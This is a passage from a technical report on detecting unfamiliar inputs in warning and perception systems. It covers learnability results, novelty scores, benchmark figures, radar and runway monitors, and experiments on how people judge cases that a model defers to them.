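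Suppose the weight is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3. A faint signal halfway between a missile and a glint might have $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0.1$, for a score of 0.49, so the system rejects it as ambiguous. A strange object that the classifier confidently labels a missile might have $r = 0.01$ and $g = 5$, for a score of 4.51, so the system rejects it too. With $r$ alone, the system would have accepted the strange object.

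### What familiar examples can teach

The difficulty is $g$. A training set of familiar inputs contains no information about how often unfamiliar sources would produce a given signal.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable over a range of situations if some algorithm, trained only on familiar inputs, comes arbitrarily close to the performance of the best available detector in all of them as the training data grow. They found that detection is not learnable over the full range of possible situations.

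The main obstacle is overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar sources produce the same signal. Suppose two worlds have identical familiar inputs. In the first, the unfamiliar source produces signals unlike any of them, while in the second it produces signals that a familiar object also produces. The algorithm receives the same training data in both worlds, so it must treat the shared signals the same way in both. If it accepts them, it misses the unfamiliar source every time in the second world, and if it rejects them, it needlessly rejects a familiar object in the first. More training data would not help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

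Removing the overlap does not always make detection learnable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, the longer version of the work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that with ordinary fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping situations only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Every digital sensor meets that condition, but this helps little in practice, because there are about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

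The results are more encouraging if a fixed gap separates the unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe a general procedure that reduces to a simple rule in this case. The system accepts an input if it lies within the gap distance of some training example and rejects everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects a familiar one only if the training data don't yet contain a close neighbour, which becomes rarer as the data grow. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection can be learnable without a fixed gap, provided the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probability density of at least one of them changes smoothly.

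The simple procedure may need an enormous amount of data. If a system takes ten measurements and each has a range ten times as wide as the gap, the familiar inputs could occupy up to ten billion cells. Unless the familiar inputs also lie within a known range, nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough.

The designers also have to know how wide the gap is. Its width depends on objects they have never encountered, so choosing this single number raises Smith's problem again.

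Franc and colleagues proved a similar impossibility result for their combined rule, and they suggest a way around it. Engineers can record unlabelled inputs from the system in use, train a second model to distinguish them from the original training data, and estimate $g$ from the differences. This should work well for inputs such as geese, which appear every spring and autumn. It can't help with the first appearance of a rare alignment of sun and cloud, because the recordings don't include one yet.

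Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, and that engineers need different algorithms for different situations.

### Uncertain, distant or from somewhere else

The theory describes what detectors could achieve at best. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the methods engineers commonly use. Some measure how uncertain a classifier is between its labels, and others measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. Neither directly estimates whether the input came from a different source than the training examples.

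A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate the two animals. The classifier never needed to learn what makes aeroplanes different from cats and dogs, so it may have no features that would reveal the difference.

They also trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and lorries and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. A distance-based novelty score barely separated the dogs from the familiar pictures, with 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

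Several popular remedies have the same weakness. One is to train many models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. But as the training data grow, the models converge and disagree less, even though unfamiliar objects still exist.

Another remedy is to add a label for "something else" and supply examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of something else. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice. Similarly, the record of natural phenomena that Russia built up after the 1983 alarm will probably help most with phenomena that resemble those already in it.

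It is also tempting to flag any input that would be rare among the training data. Li and colleagues use a simple case to show why rarity is the wrong measure. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs follow one of the same width (a standard deviation of 1) centred on 2. The ratio $g$ is then

$$g(x) = e^{2x-2}$$

The values −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a score based on rarity is the same for both. But $g$ is nearly 3,000 times as large at 2 (about 7.4) as at −2 (about 0.0025). If both sources are equally common, an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar, while an input of 2 probably isn't.

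"Wrong questions" is a little harsh. Unfamiliar inputs often confuse a classifier or produce unusual features, so these scores can still be useful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on large and varied data generally improves them. They also show that the scores are not guaranteed to work, so only tests can show how often they do.

### A harmless input that looks like a threat

Sunlit clouds that closely match a missile's signature are hard for all of these methods because they may be neither ambiguous nor novel. The simple gap procedure accepts them too, since they lie near a training example. If real missiles and sunlit clouds can produce exactly the same measurements, no detector can reliably separate them from those measurements, however much data it has.

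Whether harmless inputs and threats overlap depends on what the system measures. At Thule the moon's apparent position resembled a missile's, but its Doppler shift did not. A glint may match a missile in one reading but not move over the next ten seconds. Engineers can create the gap that the theory requires by adding such a measurement, or lose an existing gap by discarding one. The network that confused dogs with cats had not learned the features that would have separated them, although any person could tell them apart in the pictures it received.

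For an input like the Norwegian research rocket, no measurement by the sensor is enough, and the officers need the launch notice.

A high novelty score also doesn't mean that an input is harmless, since a new type of missile would be unfamiliar too. The score is a reason to defer the decision, and whoever receives the case still has to identify the object.

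## Laboratory tests of methods that flag unfamiliar inputs

No detector can recognise every unfamiliar input, but an imperfect one may still be useful. To measure how well a detector works, researchers train a classifier on some kinds of input, show it other kinds, and count how many of the unfamiliar inputs the detector flags. Most of these tests use everyday photographs, which are cheap and plentiful. A few use radar data, thermal images or aerial images.

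### Four ways to compute a novelty score

Most methods leave the trained classifier alone and calculate a score from numbers it already produces.

The simplest uses the highest class probability. The classifier gives each label $c$ a probability $p(c \mid x)$ for the input $x$, and the novelty score is

$$N_{\text{prob}}(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p(c \mid x)$$

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring each input as one minus the classifier's highest label probability, and this is still the usual baseline. If the classifier gives "threat" 95 per cent, the score is 0.05. If it splits the probability evenly between two labels, the score is 0.5.

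Its weakness is that it ignores the size of the raw scores, so 11 and 8 look the same as 1 and −2. The energy score takes the size into account:

$$N_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_c e^{s_c}$$

where $s_c$ is the raw score for label $c$. The first pair gives −11.05 and the second −1.05, so the second input looks much less familiar. This works if familiar inputs tend to produce larger raw scores. They often do, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

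Distance methods look one step earlier in the network. Just before the output, the network has reduced the input to a list of numbers $z$, called its features. Engineers run the training examples through the network, find the average features $\mu_c$ for each label, and record how widely the features vary in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the squared distance to the nearest average, scaled by the usual variation:

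$$N_{\text{dist}}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average on the first feature scores 25, but an input 5 units from the average on the second scores only 0.25, because familiar inputs often differ from the average by that much.

Real networks have hundreds of features or more, and most of them are irrelevant to any particular unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues restricted the method to the features that best exposed a given set of unfamiliar photographs, its results improved by more than 10 points on average, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so engineers could choose them only if they knew in advance what the unfamiliar inputs would be.

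The last method trains several networks from different random starting points and measures their disagreement. If network $m$ of $M$ gives probabilities $p_m$, and $H$ is entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread), the score is

$$N_{\text{dis}}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

If one network gives "threat" a probability of 95 per cent and another gives it 5 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is only 0.29 bits, and the score is the difference, 0.71 bits. If both networks give 50 per cent, the input is ambiguous to both, but the score is zero because their predictions match. The highest class probability can't separate these cases, because the average is 50 per cent in both. Networks trained on the same data may also give the same wrong answer, and the score is then low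 too.

### Checks against physics and against another sensor

Engineers can also reject an input because it behaves impossibly, without any statistics about what is novel.

A radar that tracks an approaching drone measures its distance $R_1$ at time $t_1$ and $R_2$ at time $t_2$, and it measures the speed separately from the Doppler shift. The two speeds should match, so the program computes

$$e = \left|\,v_{\text{Doppler}} - \frac{R_1 - R_2}{t_2 - t_1}\,\right|$$

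and flags the track if $e$ is larger than the measurement error. If the distance falls from 2,000 to 1,980 metres in one second but the Doppler speed is 5 metres a second, the program has probably joined echoes from two different birds.

The moon over Thule would have passed this check, because its false distance changed at the same rate as its true one, but it would have failed a check of whether its motion was consistent with gravity. At the illustrative distance of 1,330 km, an object in the radar's lower fan would be about 220 km up. An unpowered object that was almost stationary at that height would fall about 16 km in the next minute, but the moon was rising.

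Comparing data from two sensors can similarly reveal errors by either one, which applies dual phenomenology to an object's identity. If a camera program identifies a speck as a drone of width $w$, it can calculate the distance as $d = w/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the speck's apparent width in radians. A half-metre drone with an apparent width of 0.001 radians should be 500 metres away. If the radar measures 2,000 metres, the object is two metres wide and the camera program has mislabelled it. *RCRFNet*, a design for combining radar and camera data, includes a module that uses this kind of agreement between distance estimates to handle objects outside its list of categories.

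### What the usual figures mean

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of the two main figures researchers report. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The other figure is the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection, usually written FPR@95. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. The name is confusing here because "false positive" means an unfamiliar input accepted as familiar, not a false alarm about an attack.

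*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one strong image classifier on a hard test set, the detector would accept 65.0 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar. It would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of familiar images. The best AUROC for the same classifier and test set was 0.84, which sounds much better than a 65 per cent miss rate.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a detector that wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 familiar images will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among a million inputs, the detector would flag 350 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 familiar ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Even if it caught every unfamiliar input at this threshold, only about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct. A warning system would need a far stricter threshold than the one researchers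 use to compare methods, and it would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

### Photographs, easy and hard

Results depend heavily on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. The table uses figures from Rozumnyi and colleagues and from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which tests a method based on a vision-language model (a model trained on images together with text). ImageNet is the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

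| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Accepted as familiar, per 1,000 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.1 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 601 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | Plants | 12 | Rozumnyi and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Surface textures | 212 | Rozumnyi and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Surface textures | 182 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
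| ImageNet | NINCO, a hand-checked set | 169 | Rozumnyi and colleagues |
| ImageNet | NINCO, a hand-checked set | 609 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| ImageNet | Objects mislabelled in ImageNet | 650 | Rozumnyi and colleagues |

A detector that almost never mistakes a handwritten digit for a familiar photograph can still accept three out of five photographs from a closely related collection. The two NINCO figures differ by more than a factor of three because they come from different models and methods, so a single figure from one paper is a poor measure of a test set's difficulty. The figures from Rozumnyi and colleagues are also somewhat too favorable, because they are for the best of 21 detectors on each test set, chosen after seeing the results. Nobody can choose a detector that way for an input that hasn't arrived yet.

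The most systematic comparison is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). It tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The match between detector and training recipe explained another 21 per cent. No detector was best in every case.

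They also tested the common belief that a more accurate classifier is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76 per cent, the level of the standard recipe, and then declined very slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08). It may be fairer to say that further accuracy brought no benefit.

In the same study, the highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.91 when the classifier had labelled the familiar images correctly, but only 0.68 when it had labelled them incorrectly. This matters for interpreting a flag, because the score largely measures whether an image is hard to classify. A method called GRAM, which uses statistical patterns from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both cases. However, it was useless for predicting the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so a system might need both methods.

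Researchers also disagree about which test sets are easy. The 2025 survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* lists the nature photographs of iNaturalist as close to ImageNet, while Krumpl and colleagues list them as far from it. The plants in the table come from iNaturalist and were the easiest of the ImageNet tests, which supports Krumpl and colleagues' classification.

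Detectors can perform much worse on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) covers 264 settings in which a model predicts properties of materials. Every detector that had no examples of unfamiliar materials had a median AUROC within 0.01 of guessing. The strongest averaged 0.531. Methods that perform reasonably well on photographs may therefore fail completely on other kinds of data, including radar echoes.

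### What a list of names can do

The hardest test set in the table comes from a recent project that relabelled the 50,000 images researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers. The relabelling left 2,597 images that could not be confidently assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to examine each of these, using an AI-written description and a reverse image search. In 655 of them, they found an identifiable object that belonged to none of the classes. One image, originally labelled an electric ray, showed a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

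They then tried vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. A detector can compare the image with the 1,000 familiar names and also with a list of other names, and flag it if the other names fit better. If $A$ is the total match with familiar names and $B$ the total match with the others, the detector uses the share

$$\frac{A}{A+B}$$

and treats a low share as a sign of novelty. For their strongest model, the results per 1,000 unfamiliar images were:

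- 718 accepted as familiar without any list of other names
- 513 with about 19,600 names from a language model, which had listed close relatives of each familiar class
- 60 with the true names of the objects in the test images

In the third result, the model could separate nearly all the images once it was told what they showed. This isn't a usable detector, because it requires the answers, but it explains the failures by showing that the model's features were good enough and its list of names was incomplete. A designer who hasn't thought of the moon is in roughly the same position. Language models can easily lengthen the list, which helps, but about half the unfamiliar images still weren't flagged.

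### Monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on a small network that finds the runway during a landing approach. Two are their checks of the design domain and of the image's appearance. The third records the ranges of the network's internal values that accompany correct detections during training, and in use it rejects any detection whose values fall outside those ranges.

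The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. The network was wrong on about 20 per cent of them, by a strict standard of accuracy. The table converts the results to counts per 1,000 images. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the number of errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
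| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Appearance | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement one another. Together the monitors catch nearly half the errors, but they also reject 408 images in 1,000, and rejecting that many at random would have caught almost as many errors. Only the monitor inside the network clearly does better than random rejection. The comparison is a little unfair to the design-domain monitor, which is meant to reject images taken outside the stated conditions even if the network processes them correctly. Still, a pilot who lost the system on four images out of ten would probably switch it off, and Dario and colleagues acknowledge that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

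The second test used degraded images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 816 images in 1,000, and the appearance monitor rejected all of them. In thick fog, the same monitor rejected 947 in 1,000, although the network had handled 666 of those correctly. These rejections may be acceptable, since thick fog was outside the stated conditions.

A moderate blur, like frosted glass, nearly doubled the network's errors, to 386 in 1,000, but the appearance monitor rejected 194 images, almost the same number as without blur. It caught 60 errors, while rejecting 194 images at random would have caught about 75. Presumably the blur damaged details that the network needed without moving brightness, colour saturation, entropy or edges outside their usual ranges.

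The degradations changed how the scene looked but added no new kind of object. The test is therefore more informative about fog and faulty cameras than about, say, a road that resembles a runway. Hodge and colleagues see monitors of this kind as one part of a safety case, and these figures suggest they could be only a small part.

### Birds, drones and two cats

Radar can tell a drone from a bird by their moving parts. The rotors or wings add small Doppler shifts to the echo from the body, a pattern called micro-Doppler. A part moving at speed $v$ towards the radar shifts the echo by $2v/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The tips of a 24-centimetre rotor turning 100 times a second move at about 75 metres a second, which gives a shift of roughly 1,760 hertz for a 3.5-gigahertz radar. A wing flapping at 5 metres a second shifts the same radar's echo by about 120 hertz.

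Published tests mostly don't show whether radar classifiers cope well with unfamiliar objects, although one might expect them to, given such a large physical difference. In *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures*, Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues (2022) framed the problem with researchers from the defence company Thales, but they used simulated signatures. *FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN* describes a network that distinguishes six known types of drone, and would therefore have to classify a bird as one of them. The paper states that unknown drones, other objects, pure clutter and the option of rejecting an input were not evaluated.

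Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, tested unknown types by withholding one, two or three types of drone from the training data of a radar that uses signals from 5G phone masts. They added artificial signatures to the training data, made either by an ordinary generator or by one constrained by the physics of the drones. They then scored how well the system sorted signatures into the right groups, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Ordinary artificial data cut the score from 0.97 to 0.01, while physics-based data kept it at 0.97. With two unknown types, the score was 0.07 with ordinary data and 0.92 with physics-based data.

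Kulhandjian and Aslanyan call the physics "the key enabler" of this ability. But the score was already 0.97 before the ordinary artificial data sharply lowered it, so the physics seems mainly to have prevented a similar drop. The score also measures whether unknown drones form separate groups, not whether the system flags them. The unknown objects were all drones, so the experiment did not test how the system handles a harmless bird.

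The nearest thing to a test with harmless animals used a radar that recognises people by their walk. *Lightweight Gait-Based Person Identification via Transmit-Channel Differential Encoding with MIMO Millimeter-Wave Radar* tested the system on recordings of two pet cats, and it rejected all 89 three-second samples and all 44 six-second samples. This is encouraging because both the training and the rejection threshold used only human data, but the samples came from only two animals. Even if the system failed to reject 78 per cent of cats, it would still reject both of two randomly chosen cats about one time in 20.

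Flight paths are another possible clue, and closer to a check against physics. *Distinguishing a Drone from Birds Based on Trajectory Movement and Deep Learning* uses simulated paths. The researchers supply the rules of motion for both birds and drones, so success shows that a network can tell those two sets of rules apart, but a gull hovering in the wind may follow neither. Recordings of real targets exist, and *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* cites work by Jiang and colleagues that combined measured range, altitude, radial speed and echo strength.

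*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares detectors for thermal cameras across several public datasets, and even the best one missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. It did worst with tiny targets, cluttered urban backgrounds and moments when the drone and its background were equally warm. The choice of training data mattered more than the size or generation of the network. A detector that already misses this many drones cannot safely reject many unusual objects, because some of them will be drones.

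### Do large models know a strange object when they see one?

*OODBench* (2026) points out that vision-language models are trained on so much of the internet that it is hard to define which inputs are unlike their training data. It focuses on objects that don't fit their scene or have an unusual form.

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines unfamiliarity separately for each model. The researchers collected 30,752 images for 560 unusual concepts, including fictional things, culturally specific objects and images in which written words contradict the picture. A model counts as recognising an image if the match between the image and the correct phrase exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 2,000 ordinary images to set the threshold so that only about 5 per cent of such images would match any of the phrases. The 37 models recognised between 1.3 and 79.8 per cent of the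 unusual images. On a harder subset of 14,285 images, the best model recognised 59.6 per cent. Models released in 2025 averaged 52.4 per cent on that subset, compared with 51.4 per cent for those released in 2024.

The harder subset may exaggerate the failure. Luo and colleagues built it from images that an older model scored as poor matches for their assigned phrases. This selects difficult images, but it would also select any image that a web search had paired with the wrong phrase. In addition, the tested models only match pictures with phrases, and a conversational model that can reason about an image might do better.

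In *CAVE*, Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) tested conversational models on 361 photographs and screenshots from Reddit, 309 of which contained something odd. When they asked eight models to describe anything anomalous, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 57 per cent. (F1 penalises both missed oddities and invented ones.) When they told the models what the oddity was and asked why it was odd, the scores rose to between 81 and 91 per cent.

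These models were therefore much worse at noticing what was odd than at explaining it. If the same holds for warning systems, a large model would be more useful for advising a person about an input already flagged by something else than for finding such inputs. But far stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o and its contemporaries, so the 57 per cent shouldn't count as a current limit. The result also may not carry over to warning systems, because people chose to post the odd photographs on Reddit, whereas a false missile track may look ordinary.

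### Inputs that nobody chose

People chose the unfamiliar inputs in nearly all of these tests, so no test set can be relied on to include inputs that nobody thought of.

The unfamiliar inputs that researchers choose for these tests are probably also too easy to flag. They usually come from a separate collection, which may differ from the familiar one in its cameras or backgrounds as well as its objects, and Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that a detector can exploit such differences. Their own 655 images avoid this problem because they come from ImageNet itself, whose makers had included them by mistake. They are about as close as a laboratory test has come to inputs that nobody planned for. With the same classifier, 650 in 1,000 of these images were accepted as familiar, compared with 482 in 1,000 from the hardest of the other collections. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since these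 images had already fooled people and more than half show a close relative of a familiar class. But a harmless input that sets off a warning system also has to resemble a threat, so the higher figure is probably the better guide.

Many researchers also bias their results by tuning a detector on some images from an unfamiliar collection and then testing it on other images from the same collection. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that this inflates the apparent gain from tuning, because the detector partly learns to recognise that collection. Researchers can avoid this by testing on a collection they did not use for tuning.

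Engineers who build a detector for birds and drones can run a similar test by leaving out one class at a time. They remove geese from the training data, train the system, check whether it flags geese, and repeat this for every other class. All the recordings come from the same sensor, so the system can't use a change of camera to spot the missing class. Engineers should report the result for the worst class as well as the average. If a detector flags 95 per cent of inputs from nine classes and 5 per cent from the tenth, the average of 86 per cent hides the failure on the tenth. The test is still limited to classes that somebody has recorded and named.

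Field data can include things that nobody named, some of them only patches of noise. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey near wind turbines. A traditional blob-detection method reported many noisy patches as objects. Learned detectors made far fewer of these mistakes, but one of them found only about 62 per cent of its target objects.

To find new kinds of input in field data, people have to sample the inputs that the detector accepted as well as examine those it flagged. If they examine only the flagged inputs, they will miss the new ones that the detector wrongly accepted, which were the majority of new inputs in the hardest image test. If one accepted input in 100,000 is new, they need to examine about 300,000 accepted inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example.

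## Experiments on people who must judge the flagged case

Deferring a flagged case to a person helps only if that person judges it better than the machine would have, and in experiments people's advantage is often small.

### Hard for the machine, hard for the person

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A model scored each picture for the presence of an animal and deferred to a person if the score fell in a middle range where a person was more likely to be right. On past pictures, individual volunteers had been right 96.1 per cent of the time and the model 97.2 per cent. Always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent, so deferral looked promising.

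The researchers then recruited 198 people online, gave them a short training, and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures, half of which the model had misclassified. People who knew nothing about the model's output were right on 58.4 per cent of the pictures, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They scored 66.3 per cent on the pictures the model had classified correctly and only 50.5 per cent on the rest.

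In ordinary running the model was right on 57.7 per cent of the pictures it deferred. Applying the participants' two scores to that mix gives

$$0.577 \times 66.3\% + 0.423 \times 50.5\% \approx 59.6\%$$

So these people would have beaten the model by about two percentage points on the 1 per cent of pictures that it deferred. More experienced volunteers might do better. But *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compared 1,854 American adults with six AI models on content moderation, also suggests that people and machines tend to struggle with the same cases. A person who receives only what the machine received may add little. Officers at Thule and Serpukhov-15 had other information, such as Khrushchev's whereabouts or the small number of missiles.

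### Whether to show the machine's guess

Bondi and colleagues varied what people learned about each picture. Accuracy was 61.9 per cent when the message said only that the model had deferred, about 59 per cent when it also gave the model's guess, 58.4 per cent with no message, and about 56.5 per cent with the guess alone. (The two approximate figures follow from averages in the paper.)

Wrong guesses from the model lowered people's accuracy more than correct ones raised it. On pictures the model had misclassified, showing the guess alone cut accuracy to 41.9 per cent, well below chance. On pictures it had classified correctly, the guess raised accuracy by only 5.1 points, because most people already agreed with the model and few changed their minds. People also followed the guess more when they were unsure, and deferred cases tend to make people unsure.

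It is less clear why the deferral message helped. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated harder on pictures they believed were difficult. But participants saw the message on only half the pictures, and nobody told them that the model had deferred on all 80. An operator who sees only deferred cases would have no easier ones to compare them with, so the message might help less.

A warning crew can't always work without seeing the machine's classification, since "possible missile" may be the reason for the call. One compromise is to ask crew members for their own judgement before showing them the classification.

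### Wrong advice about aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Each person did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, an AI or a human analyst offered advice after the person's first answer, and the person could then change it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

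The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. The figures are consistent with that, but they combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. There were also few people at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

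People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds added time pressure but also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging for military training, though the cadets took part three years later, when AI was far more familiar.

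Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. It is based on 1,592 civilian trials, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580). If those rounds were included, someone who began with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

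The cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust. The reaction was sensible, but the researchers had assigned the descriptions independently of whether the advice was correct, so the descriptions could not help the cadets tell good advice from bad.

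An explanation from the machine doesn't necessarily help people judge a flagged case. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, while designs that made people check the output independently worked best.

### What abstention does to trust

People who receive a deferred case should also be free to say that they can't identify it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less likely to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. In one of its studies, 310 Americans were given six questions and could decline to answer any of them. Some were offered prerecorded answers from a language model.

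When an AI sometimes abstains, people also treat its other answers differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a personal finance experiment comparing an AI that advised on every decision with one that abstained on randomly chosen ones. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the AI that abstained, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. Other people tended to accept less of its advice.

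Warning officers probably belong to the first group. If they trust a system more because it sometimes abstains, they may be less suspicious of a confident label on an unfamiliar object that the novelty detector missed. The finance experiment couldn't reveal this danger because all its advice was sound.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the cost of deferring as fixed, whoever receives the case. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also take into account how well the person is likely to do. Let $q_M(x)$ be the estimated chance that the model is right about input $x$, $q_P(x)$ the same for the person, and $c$ the cost of asking, in the same units. In its simplest form, the system defers when

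$$q_P(x) - c > q_M(x)$$

Suppose asking a person carries a penalty of 5 percentage points. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the person has a 75 per cent chance, the system defers to the person. If the person's chance is only 62 per cent, the system keeps the case, however uncertain its prediction, because the person's 2-point advantage is smaller than the penalty.

To estimate $q_P$, engineers need many past cases with both the person's answer and the truth. No crew has such a record for real attacks. The person's reliability also changes during a shift, and Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most methods assume it is fixed. Their method tracks the person's recent successes and failures. In missile warning, nearly all of that record would come from harmless events, so it would mostly measure how well the operator dismisses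 them.

For an input that neither the model nor the person has seen, the system's estimates of their accuracy are both extrapolations. If the moon's echo resembles a strong missile echo, the system might estimate the model's accuracy at 97 per cent and the officer's at 90, and so keep the case even if $c$ were zero. If it did defer, the 90 per cent would still describe the officer's skill with ordinary echoes. A separate novelty score could override the comparison. The case should then go to someone with different information, who may not have the best record.

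Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested how altered inputs affect methods for deciding which cases a model should defer to a doctor. They trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, using 101,442 eye photographs. One learned method mostly deferred diseased eyes, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the photographs, this method's accuracy on the remaining cases fell as it deferred more, so it was deferring cases it would have got right. Some methods that only measured the model's uncertainty performed better. Every model classified photographs from a different camera so badly that the researchers did not test deferral on them. No doctors took part, so the study did not test how doctors would judge the deferred cases.

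### How many cases a small crew can examine

Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would send people about 1,000 of 109,000 pictures a month, which would take just under three hours to check at 10 seconds each. They compare this with 302 hours for the whole collection. That total assumes 10 seconds for every picture, but they say that easy ones take about one second. By their own timings, the whole collection would take about 33 hours, so the system would save about 30 hours rather than 300.

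Warning cases take longer and can't wait until the end of the month. Suppose each flagged case occupies one person for three minutes on average, and two people are on duty. They can examine at most 40 an hour. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula for two people gives the average wait before anyone looks at a case:

$$W = t\,\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

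where $t$ is the average examination time and $\rho$ is the arrival rate as a share of the maximum.

| Flagged cases per hour | Share of the maximum | Average wait |
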